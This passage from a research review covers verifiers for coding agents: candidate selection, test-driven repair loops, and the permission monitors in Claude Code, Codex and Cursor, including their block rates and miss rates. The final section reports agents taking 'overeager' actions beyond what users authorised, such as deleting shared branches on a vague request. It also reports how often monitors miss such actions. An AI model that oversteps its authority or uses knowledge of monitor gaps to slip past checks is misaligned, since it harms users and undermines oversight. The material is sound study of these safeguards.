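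Using R4P to choose among 16 candidates from a small agent called Mini-SE raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 26.2% to 32.8%, a gain of 6.6 points. Xu and colleagues had already used R4P's verdicts as the only reward in training Mini-SE, which raised its single-attempt score by 10.0 points. R4P also helped to choose among patches from DeepSWE, an agent it had not been used to train, and did about as well as DeepSWE's own test-running verifier.

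### A weaker model as the verifier

The critics above needed special training, but an ordinary language model can also choose between candidates. However, models asked for a score out of five or ten tend to give both candidates the same score. On Terminal-Bench, a conventional judge gave tied scores in 27% of comparisons.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* reduces ties by using the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible score before it prints one. The verifier reads two complete runs and scores each on a 20-level scale by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives one run a 60% chance of a 15 and a 40% chance of a 16, that run gets 15.4. A slightly better run might get 15.6, whereas a conventional judge, which prints one whole number per run, could give both the same score. The system repeats this for three criteria: whether the run meets the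 specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors. It then combines the comparisons in a tournament.

In one example, the task was to speed up a database query without changing its results. Two runs produced faster queries, but only one checked the new query against the original on the real database. In 100 repeated comparisons, a conventional five-level judge gave the runs equal scores 88 times and scored the correct run higher 12 times. The 20-level average was higher for the correct run 77 times and for the wrong one 23 times.

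In an April post on the method, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) reported that using it to choose among five runs of Claude Opus 4.6 raised the Terminal-Bench score from 81.8% to 86.4%. Their July paper used a different generator and different agent software. Five runs of GPT-5.5 averaged 83.1%, selection raised the score to 86.5%, and coverage was 92.1%, so selection achieved 38% of the possible gain. Selection improved the score in both experiments even though the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was an older and less capable model than either generator.

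The method gained less on SWE-bench Verified. The pool held one run each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Random choice scored 76.1%, selection scored 78.2%, and coverage was 84.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 by itself scored 76.8%, so selection scored only 1.4 points higher than the best model in the pool.

The developers also built an extension for coding agents that sits between the agent and the model provider. It requests several candidates in parallel, uses the verifier's scores to choose the best one to submit, and displays those scores so that a person can monitor the agent's progress.

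### Verifiers that look for disagreements

In programming contests, writing a test with its correct output can be as hard as solving the problem. A common alternative is to generate only inputs, run every candidate program on them, and hold a vote that favours the programs whose outputs match the most others. This works poorly with random inputs, because most wrong programs give the right answer on most inputs. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), voting on 16 of the benchmark's own inputs beat voting on 64 random ones by a wide margin.

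Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained a verifier to find inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs. The verifier receives a problem and two programs, which it can run any number of times before writing a short program that generates a test input. The training reward was 1 if the input was valid and the two programs' outputs differed, 0 if their outputs matched, and −1 if the input was invalid. At deployment, the verifier generates inputs for many pairs, and every candidate runs on every input. For each input, each program in the largest group with matching outputs gets one vote, and the system submits the program with the most votes.

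The experiments compared several selectors on 64 candidate programs from Qwen3-235B, an open model. The reward model in the table reads each program and scores it without running any code.

| Benchmark | Random choice | Reward model | CodeT | Random inputs | Agentic verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 75.4% | 73.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 74.7% | 74.9% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 82.9% |
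| OJBench | 37.1% | 34.9% | 40.6% | 44.2% | 48.6% |
| ICPC-Eval | 23.6% | 22.0% | 27.4% | 29.7% | 31.2% |
| CodeForces | 39.7% | 34.4% | 46.9% | 45.4% | 50.9% |

The agentic verifier gained 7.6 to 11.5 points. The reward model did worse than random choice on four of the five benchmarks, and its score fell on all five when the number of candidates rose from 8 to 64. Selecting the top-scoring candidate is prone to this kind of decline.

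All the methods that run code had the same budget of 512 inputs or tests per problem, but they used different amounts of computation because the agentic verifier produces each input in a separate session of reasoning and running code. Training mattered more than size on OJBench, where the trained 30-billion-parameter verifier brought the score to 47.3% with 64 inputs, while an untrained model more than seven times larger in the same role reached 43.2%.

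An input on which two programs differ does not show which one is right. The vote chooses between them on the assumption that correct programs agree with each other more often than wrong ones do. If most candidates share a mistake, better inputs may only make the vote favor a wrong program more decisively.

### Guidance at each step

An agent that repairs a repository may take 40 or 50 actions, and a bad early action can make the rest useless. If a task needs ten decisions and the agent gets each right 80% of the time, with no chance to recover from a mistake, about 11% of runs succeed. Raising the rate to 90% would more than triple that, to about 35%. A verifier that improves individual actions could therefore raise the success rate more than one that only checks finished patches.

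Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, trained a value function to choose an agent's actions. It estimates the chance that a run will succeed if the agent takes a given action next, with a discount for the number of steps remaining. At each step the agent proposes several actions, the value function scores them, and the agent executes only the highest-scoring one. The method never undoes an action, which matters because software can't reliably save the state of the agent's container and restore it to explore another branch.

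The main experiments used 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B. The agent solved 22.8% of tasks without guidance from the value function and 32.4% with it. Using the value function to choose among ten finished runs gave 37.6%, and combining the two methods gave 44.1%. With GPT-4o, guidance raised the score from 22.0% to 29.2%, choosing among five runs gave 34.0%, and the combination gave 40.0%. On all 500 tasks, the Qwen-based agent solved 40.8% with eight candidate actions per step and 15 runs.

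The 22.8% baseline already includes a simple check for whether the agent submitted a patch. Some runs end without one, usually because the agent has run out of room in its input. Restarting those runs up to ten times raised the score from 16.2% to 22.8%, a gain of 6.6 points.

Guidance at each step also changes which programs are in the pool, so unlike selection among finished runs, it can raise coverage. Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in *EGSS*. Their system calls a judge only when the agent is unusually uncertain about which tool to use next, which happens at about a quarter of steps. After the runs finish, it merges the tests the agent wrote across all of them into one suite, discards patches that fail too many of those tests, and has three models vote on the rest. They compared this selector with one in which agents reviewed each patch and then voted.

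| GLM-4.6 with eight attempts | Reviewing agents select | Merged tests select | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 68.2% | 70.4% | 76.6% |
| Runs with guidance | 71.0% | 74.6% | 79.6% |

A single run of GLM-4.6, an open model, solved 65.8%. Guidance raised coverage by three points, and merging the tests helped with or without guidance. However, differences of a point or two in this study deserve little weight because its tables are inconsistent. Kimi-K2-Instruct with four attempts scores 70.6% in one table and 68.4% in another.

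### What the gains cost

Most of these results compare one attempt with many, which leaves open whether the extra computation was worthwhile. A developer might do better to pay for a stronger model, for both contest problems and repository repairs. Ehrlich and colleagues compared spending a fixed budget on more patches with spending it on more rounds of revision per patch, and found that similar spending often produced similar coverage. Mao and colleagues found that their full method with four attempts beat ordinary runs and reviewing agents with eight, while using about 40% fewer tokens in total.

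*SWE-VERIFIER* compares costs most directly, using two recent generators on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Its small critic scored the agent's first proposed action low enough to require alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps.

| Use of the verifier | MiniMax-M2.7 | Relative cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Choose among three finished runs | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
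| Compare actions at every step, generator as judge | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Compare actions at every step, small model as judge | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Compare actions at selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

The selection among finished runs used the *LLM-as-a-Verifier* method, but the generator judged its own work. This captured 6% of the possible gain for MiniMax-M2.7 and 21% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and cost more than three times as much as a single run. Checking a few steps did as well or better and cost about a tenth more than a single run.

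These differences are small compared with the reported uncertainty, which is around one point for most entries. The costs also exclude computation for the small critic, which ran locally. The developers chose the threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 using 202 of the tasks on which they then tested it, which could slightly inflate the measured gain. They did not retune the threshold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the gain was almost the same, at 1.7 points. Even an untrained version of the small model, used selectively, added 1.5 points to MiniMax-M2.7 and 1.0 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so much of the benefit came from deciding when to look for alternatives.

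### Do gains shrink as generators improve?

On SWE-bench Verified, they appear to. The table lists gains from choosing among finished runs, ordered by how often the generator succeeded without selection.

| Study | Generator | Attempts | Without selection | With selection | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zainullina and colleagues (50 tasks) | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B | 10 | 22.8% | 37.6% | 14.8 |
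| Xu and colleagues | Mini-SE | 16 | 26.2% | 32.8% | 6.6 |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 45.8% | 57.4% | 11.6 |
| Wang | OpenHands agent | 5 | 60.6% | 66.4% | 5.8 |
| Mao and colleagues | GLM-4.6 | 8 | 65.8% | 70.4% | 4.6 |
| *SWE-VERIFIER* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 72.6% | 74.3% | 1.7 |
| *SWE-VERIFIER* | MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 0.4 |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier* | Three models | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 2.1 |

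Part of the trend is an artefact, because the studies with the strongest generators also made the fewest attempts, and the studies used different verifiers. But some shrinkage is unavoidable, because selection can only help on tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail, and there are few of those when a generator solves nearly everything or nearly nothing. With five independent attempts, the gap between random choice and coverage is widest, at 53 points, for tasks that the generator solves about a third of the time. The gap is 10 points at a solve rate of 90% and 18 points at 5%. On SWE-bench Verified, faults in the benchmark's own tests narrow the gap further, since no selector can fix them.

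The gain shrinks as the generator does better on the particular tasks, so harder tasks can restore it. The contest experiments by Ma and colleagues included a weaker generator, Qwen3-30B, with the same verifier and number of candidates. Moving to the stronger Qwen3-235B reduced the gain on three benchmarks, including USACO, where it fell from 11.7 points to 8.7. But on OJBench, where the weaker model solved only 29% of problems in one attempt, the gain rose from 6.0 points to 11.5. The paper also reports much larger gains on OJBench's hard problems than on its easy ones, but no weighted average of those figures can produce the overall result, so they probably cover only some of the problems.

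Percentage points understate gains when scores are already high. On Terminal-Bench, selection raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 81.8% to 86.4%, which removed a quarter of its failures. CodeMonkeys gained more than twice as many points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but removed only about a fifth of the failures.

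## What does execution feedback add beyond more attempts?

A system that chooses among finished attempts can only submit a program the generator has already written, so coverage limits its success rate. Execution feedback can get past that limit because an error message or a failed test changes the generator's input, and the generator may write a program it would never have written unaided. In experiments with correct tests, repair has usually raised the solve rate, but often by little more than the same number of fresh attempts would have. With wrong tests, repair has turned correct programs into incorrect ones.

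### A repair loop on one function

Suppose a developer asks for a function called median that returns the median of a list of numbers. The generator's first version sorts the list and returns the item at the halfway position. A test checks that median([1, 2, 3, 4]) returns 2.5, but the function returns 3. The surrounding software adds the failed program and the test result to the generator's input and prompts it for a revision. The generator adds a case that averages the two middle values when the list has an even length. The software runs the test again, the function returns 2.5, and the loop stops. If the test had kept failing, the loop would have stopped after a fixed number of rounds.

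The software could have returned any of three kinds of feedback:

- A bare rejection, which states only that the program is wrong.
- A failing case, which gives the input [1, 2, 3, 4], the expected output 2.5 and the actual output 3. If the program crashes, an error message replaces the actual output.
- A written explanation, for example that a list of even length has two middle values and the function uses only one of them.

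Running the test is enough to reject a program or identify a case it fails. Explaining why it failed requires further analysis by the generator, another model or a person. Even if the generator learns only that its program was rejected, its next try differs from a fresh attempt if it can see that program.

### Repair compared with a fresh attempt

A higher solve rate after repair doesn't show that the feedback helped, because a fresh attempt would also have solved some of the failed tasks. Repair is better only if it is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt after the same failure. The fresh attempt's chance of success is usually below pass@1, because the tasks left after a failure are harder than average.

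If a generator solves half of its tasks with probability 0.6 per attempt and never solves the other half, and the tests are perfect, one attempt solves 30% of tasks. The other 70% are made up of 20% that the generator could solve and 50% that it can't. A fresh attempt solves 60% of that 20%, or 12% of all tasks. That is 17% of the failures, and it brings the total to 42%. If the generator instead repairs 30% of its failed programs, it solves another 21% of all tasks, for a total of 51%.

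The 30% repair rate equals pass@1, but it is nearly twice the rate at which a fresh attempt solves the tasks that failed. Repair brings the total solved to 51%, whereas fresh attempts never solve more than half of the tasks, however many are made. Fixing every failure on the tasks that fresh attempts can solve would give a repair rate of only 29%, so the feedback must have led the generator to solve some tasks that it would otherwise never solve. The argument that a verifier can't supply solutions beyond the generator's reach therefore applies to verifiers that only accept, reject or rank programs, but not to those that also return reasons for a failure.

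The comparison should also account for compute. In a repair round, the generator takes its old program and the feedback as input, and it often produces an explanation before any code, so one round can use more compute than a fresh attempt.

### Early results with correct tests

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, gave models a few worked examples of debugging in the prompt and let them revise their programs for up to ten rounds, without extra training. One benchmark, TransCoder, had 560 C++ functions to translate into Python, with ten tests each. Another, MBPP, had three tests per problem, and the models saw only one of them. In an ablation, the researchers didn't run the tests, so the models had to judge for themselves whether their programs were correct. The table shows solve rates for GPT-4 and Codex, an older OpenAI model for code.

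| Feedback | Codex, TransCoder | GPT-4, TransCoder | Codex, MBPP | GPT-4, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.4% | 77.3% | 61.4% | 72.8% |
| Bare verdict from the model itself | 83.4% | 78.2% | 57.6% | 76.0% |
| Bare verdict, using the tests | 89.3% | 80.9% | 68.2% | 78.8% |
| Test results | 91.6% | 88.8% | 69.4% | 80.6% |
| Test results and explanation | 92.5% | 90.4% | 69.8% | 80.4% |

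Execution accounts for most of the gain in three of the four columns. On TransCoder, GPT-4 gained less than a point when it only judged its own code right or wrong, and over 11 points when it received test results. On MBPP, Codex did worse when it relied on its own verdicts than with no repair at all, so it must have broken more programs than it fixed.

Telling a model only that its program had failed the tests was often enough. On MBPP, this raised GPT-4's score by 6.0 points, compared with 7.8 points for full test results. The details mattered more when GPT-4 translated code on TransCoder, where they added another 7.9 points. More than 30% of the successful repairs on TransCoder dealt with differences between the two programming languages, which are easier to spot when the code runs. On MBPP, more than 10% of the wrong programs needed only a different order or type of arguments. In those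 cases, the feedback may have supplied a detail of the task rather than help with programming.

The MBPP gains are better evidence of correct code than the TransCoder gains, because on TransCoder the same tests provided the feedback and determined the score. However, the rows in the table compare repair with a single program, and the fair comparison is with more attempts. Another experiment in the paper comes closer to that. Codex wrote ten programs for each MBPP problem, and the system chose one using the visible test and a vote among the outputs. This solved 72.2% of the problems, more than the 69.8% from repairing a single program. Repairing the chosen program raised the score to 75.6%. Repair therefore added 8.4 points after one attempt but only 3.4 after ten attempts and selection.

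In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repair with resampling at equal budgets. The generator wrote several initial programs, then one or more repairs of each, and every repair had its own explanation of the failure. The baseline sampled the same total number of programs from scratch. Either method succeeded if any of its programs passed all the tests.

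On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of contest and interview questions, GPT-4 did best with many initial programs and few repairs. Ten initial programs with one repair each gave a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs, while two initial programs with ten repairs each gave 0.97 times the rate of 22 fresh ones. Repair raised GPT-4's pass rate by at most about 8% relative to fresh programs alone. GPT-3.5 gained only slightly, and only with the largest budgets. These comparisons count programs, which favours repair because it ignores the text of the explanations, but the general pattern was the same when the researchers counted tokens.

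Repair has only a small advantage over resampling, partly because the two tend to work on the same tasks. GPT-4 repaired 29% of its failed programs on introductory problems but only 9% on interview and competition problems. The introductory problems are also the ones a fresh attempt is likely to solve.

Better explanations made a much larger difference. On HumanEval, 9% of Code Llama's repairs succeeded with its own explanations, 20% with GPT-3.5's and 39% with GPT-4's. Olausson and colleagues also recruited 16 people, mostly graduate students, to explain the faults in 40 failed programs written by GPT-4. With their explanations, GPT-4's repair rate rose from 33% to 53%. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and seven of the human ones were plainly inaccurate. Only two of the human explanations contained pseudocode or Python, so GPT-4 was not simply copying code.

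These results weaken the argument that a verifier contributes no skill of its own. A verifier that explains failures can pass on programming knowledge from a stronger model or a person, so the deployed system solves more tasks without any change to the generator's weights.

### Why later rounds achieve less

Repair loops make most of their progress in the first few rounds. In the Self-Debug experiments, most successful repairs finished within three. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured the decline for 18 models on HumanEval, using one initial program and five rounds of repair. They fitted the effectiveness of each attempt to the curve

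E(t) = E₀ × e^(−λt),

where E₀ is the share of problems solved at the first attempt, t is the number of debugging rounds and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ rounds, which is about 1.5 rounds for Qwen2.5-Coder and half a round for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

The curve can fall even if models don't get worse at debugging as they go on. The success rate of fresh attempts also falls, because the easy tasks are solved first and drop out. In the earlier example, a fresh attempt succeeds 30% of the time at first, 17% after one failure and 8% after two, even though the generator hasn't changed. The fitted curve also starts from the success rate for writing a program, so part of the first drop comes from the difference between writing programs and repairing them.

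In a more informative experiment, Adnan and Kuhn kept the total at six attempts but restarted the model partway through, giving it only the original problem. The restart should have lowered scores if the old conversation was helping, but each of the nine models improved with at least one of the two restart points tested for it. Two models did slightly worse with the earlier restart. With a restart after one debugging round, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 82.3% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 84.1% to 92.1%. Adnan and Kuhn had calculated the restart points from the same 164 problems, which may have inflated the gains.

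The benefit of restarting fits the APPS results, in which two initial programs with ten repairs each did worse than fresh attempts. This is likely because a model that sees its failed program keeps making small changes to an approach that can't work. The CodeMonkeys study, which used a newer model and real repositories, found a smaller difference between adding attempts and adding rounds of revision.

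Some gains from repair may come from putting an already correct program into the right format. A reasoning version of the Phi-4 model gained 22 points over five rounds, compared with about ten for the ordinary version. Adnan and Kuhn attribute the larger gain to reasoning ability, but they also suspect that the reasoning version's first answers were hard to parse.

### When the test is wrong

Suppose the generator has written a correct median function, but the test requires median([1, 2, 3, 4]) to equal 2. A system that only resamples would reject the correct function and draw another program. A repair loop would pass the failure back to the generator, which might then change the function to return the lower middle value, 2, instead of 2.5. The new version would pass the test, so the loop would stop and submit it.

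*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. Four models wrote ten tests for each problem and used them to debug their own programs. The table gives solve rates after two rounds of repair on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more hidden tests.

| Model | No repair | Benchmark tests, failing case | Own tests, bare rejection | Own tests, failing case |
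|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% |

Repair helped all four models when the tests came from the benchmark and harmed all four when the models wrote the tests themselves. With self-written tests, more detailed feedback did more harm. A model told only that its program failed can still keep the program if it is correct, but a model shown a wrong expected output may change the program to produce it.

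About 90% of the expected outputs in GPT-4o's tests were correct. But a program had to pass the whole set of tests, and only 59% of GPT-4o's sets and 45% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's had no wrong outputs.

Whether repair helps overall depends on how often the first program is right. Let p be that probability, and let t and f be the verifier's true and false acceptance rates, as before. Let r be the chance that a revision fixes a wrong program, and b the chance that it breaks a correct one. One round of repair changes the success rate by

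(1 − p)(1 − f)r − p(1 − t)b.

The first term covers wrong programs that the verifier rejects and the generator fixes, and the second covers correct programs that the verifier rejects and the generator breaks. When t is 90% and f is 10%, fewer than one in 20 rejections are mistaken if the generator is right 30% of the time, but half are mistaken if it is right 90% of the time. In the second case, repair helps only if the generator is more likely to fix a wrong program than to break a correct one. A test suite that helps a weak generator can therefore harm a strong one on the same tasks.

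The same tests should be more useful on harder problems, and for GPT-4o they were. Two rounds of feedback from its own tests raised its LiveCodeBench score from 46.0% to 49.1% when it was told only that its code had failed, and to 48.0% when it was shown the failing cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not improve when told only that its code had failed. When shown the failing cases, it fell from 55.8% to 49.3%, mostly because it did worse on the easy and medium problems.

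Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried leaving out the expected outputs. The system ran the program on a generated input and showed the model how the program's variables changed, but not whether the result was right. GPT-4o gained 1.6 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.6 on MBPP+, the extended version of MBPP. The other models' results on the shorter problems were mixed, and the losses were mostly smaller than those from failing cases. Running code can therefore help a generator even when nobody knows the right answer, because it shows what the program does.

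### Verifier calls inside a single attempt

The experiments above added the repair loop to a model that would otherwise have written one program and stopped. Modern coding agents routinely run code as they work. An agent's pass@1 usually means that it submitted one patch, which it may have tested and revised many times beforehand.

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) counted such checks in 3,000 public runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, all from the benchmark's "bash only" leaderboard.

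| Model | Solve rate | Tasks with new test files | Test runs per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 5.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.6 |

The last column averages over the solved tasks for which the agent wrote test files, and GPT-5.2 wrote too few for a useful average. The counts leave out checks typed directly into the command line and runs of the project's existing tests, so the agents probably checked their work more often than the table shows.

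Even on a leaderboard designed to compare models, then, pass@1 measures what a model achieves with execution feedback, not in one unaided attempt. If adding a new verifier to one of these agents barely changes the score, that doesn't show that verification has no effect on capability, because the agent's own checks may already have produced most of the available gain.

To see how much the new test files matter, Chen, Peng and colleagues changed the prompt for four of the models to encourage or discourage writing them. The agents started or stopped writing them as requested on 37% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model. The number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant. The number of calls or tokens changed substantially for three of the models.

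This experiment added or removed test files but left agents able to run code. An agent that writes no new tests can still reproduce the bug, run the existing tests and print values. The test files contained more print statements than assertions, which suggests that agents often use tests to see what the code does. The result is evidence that extra test files add little for these models, but it doesn't show how the models would perform if they couldn't run code at all.

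Test quality may matter more than quantity. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test-writing tasks, checks whether a model's tests catch deliberately broken code. Stronger models wrote fewer tests, but their tests were more precise and better at catching the right failures.

*Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) tried to improve an agent's tests by having the agent reason about inputs and expected outputs before writing any tests. Adding this step raised the solve rate of an agent based on MiniMax-M3 from 61% to 68% on a subset of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 repository tasks. Both versions generated and ran tests, so the seven-point gain came from the reasoning step, not from adding execution.

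## What happens when a monitor's refusal goes back to the coding agent?

When a monitor blocks a command, the software running a current coding agent usually returns the refusal and its reason to the agent, which then looks for another way to finish the task. This is much like repair from test output, except that the monitor checks whether an action is allowed rather than whether the code is correct. Anthropic, OpenAI and the code-editor company Cursor have released monitors of this kind.

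Such a monitor can increase or decrease the amount of work an agent completes, depending on the alternative. In most tests, an agent with no monitor completes somewhat more tasks than one with a monitor, but it also does more damage. An agent that waits for a person to approve each risky action gets less done in a day than a monitored one, and an agent that its developer considers too dangerous to run gets nothing done.

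### One blocked command in Claude Code

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it edits a file or runs most commands. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a second model that returns a verdict on an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and some exist only on the user's computer and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

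File reads skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project, which version control can undo. A command that deletes branches on a server goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags the command, it processes the same input again and reasons before returning a final verdict.

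Auto mode would block this deletion because the request was vague, the action was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. Claude Code returns the denial to the agent as if it were the command's output, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. The agent could then delete only the local branches or ask the user which ones to remove. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

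In the original design, reaching either limit ended any run that had no user to ask. According to the product's current documentation, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent now keeps working, but the blocked action still doesn't run.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' real sessions, and it blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The first pass alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the benign ones, so adding the second pass made mistaken blocks much rarer but let more overeager actions through.

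At a rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 benign actions has a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block, assuming such blocks are independent. A monitor that ended the run at every block would therefore stop more than half of such runs by mistake. Because the agent can continue after a block, a mistaken one usually adds just one retry.

### How does the monitor compare with a person?

Manual approval protects users only if they read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

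The company also paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The testers' refusal rate fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

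The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes couldn't harm them, so they may have paid less attention than developers do on their own projects. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may be why the classifier missed fewer of them (11%) than of the real overeager actions (17%). But the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these caveats to explain easily. A user who approves nearly everything loses little protection by switching to auto mode and spends much less time waiting.

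Evidence from ordinary use is weaker but consistent with this. Anthropic had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. These were not random samples of users or tasks, so people in the two modes may have been doing different kinds of work.

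### Auto-review in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and its access to the network, and it needs approval for anything outside those limits. Auto-review sends eligible requests to a separate reviewing agent instead of a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of auto-review with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

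| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| The action ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approved it | 713 |
| The reviewer denied it and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| The reviewer denied it and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 requests to act outside the sandbox would have stopped the agent, but only three did under Auto-review. This is consistent with OpenAI's estimate that Auto-review makes sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often. Automatic approval accounts for almost all of the reduction, having prevented 713 stops, while recovery after a denial prevented four. These ratios depend on the work and on how the user configures the sandbox.

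According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, when the reviewer denies an action, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. It may continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and otherwise has to stop and ask. Three consecutive denials, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end Codex's current turn. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks that retry too.

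In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. These rates are little help in judging whether Auto-review is more accurate than Claude Code's classifier, because the two monitors review different sets of actions and Anthropic's overeager examples came from real sessions.

Cursor's monitor, Auto-review, is a small model that can read project files before it returns a verdict. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and returns an explanation to the agent. About 7% of chats that use Auto-review interrupt the user at least once.

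### Does the reason help the agent finish?

At OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable way forward after more than half of denials. A simple calculation shows how much that could matter in a long run. Let b be the chance that the monitor blocks an action, r the chance that the agent finds another way after a block, and m the number of actions in the run. If a block without a recovery ends the run, and blocks are independent, the chance of reaching the end is

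(1 − b(1 − r))ᵐ.

If a monitor mistakenly blocks 0.4% of actions, which is Anthropic's rate, and the agent never recovers from a block, 45% of 200-action runs would reach the end. If the agent recovers four times out of seven, as in OpenAI's snapshot, 71% would.

That calculation doesn't isolate the effect of giving a reason, because an agent might also recover from a bare refusal. A reason can add information about what the monitor would accept. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is about to send a refund to the wrong account. The agent learns from the denial that the recipient doesn't match the user's request, and then pays the right person.

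Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, compared refusals with and without reasons, although they used customer-service agents, not coding agents. Their monitor checks each proposed action against formal rules. A bare refusal told the agent only that the action hadn't run. A refusal with a reason also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. The table shows the share of tasks that each of five Qwen models completed, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

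| Model size | No monitor | Bare refusal | Refusal with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| 9 | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| 27 | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

On average, the monitor lowered the success rate by 3.8 points when it refused without giving reasons and by 1.8 points when it gave them, so the reasons made up for about half of the loss. Giving reasons also raised the number of recovered actions from 34 to 48. But the largest model did worse with reasons than without them. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so differences of a few points for a single model could be due to chance.

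Telling an agent why its action was refused can't help if the rules forbid what the task requires. On a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read data but not change it. Success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% without the monitor to 12.5% with it, even though the agents received reasons for the refusals.

There is also evidence on coding agents, but it doesn't separate the effect of giving a reason for a refusal from the effect of the rest of the monitor. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a monitor that runs each command in a sandbox and gives a language model a summary of the command's effects. The system keeps the result if the model approves, and otherwise undoes the command and returns a reason to the agent.

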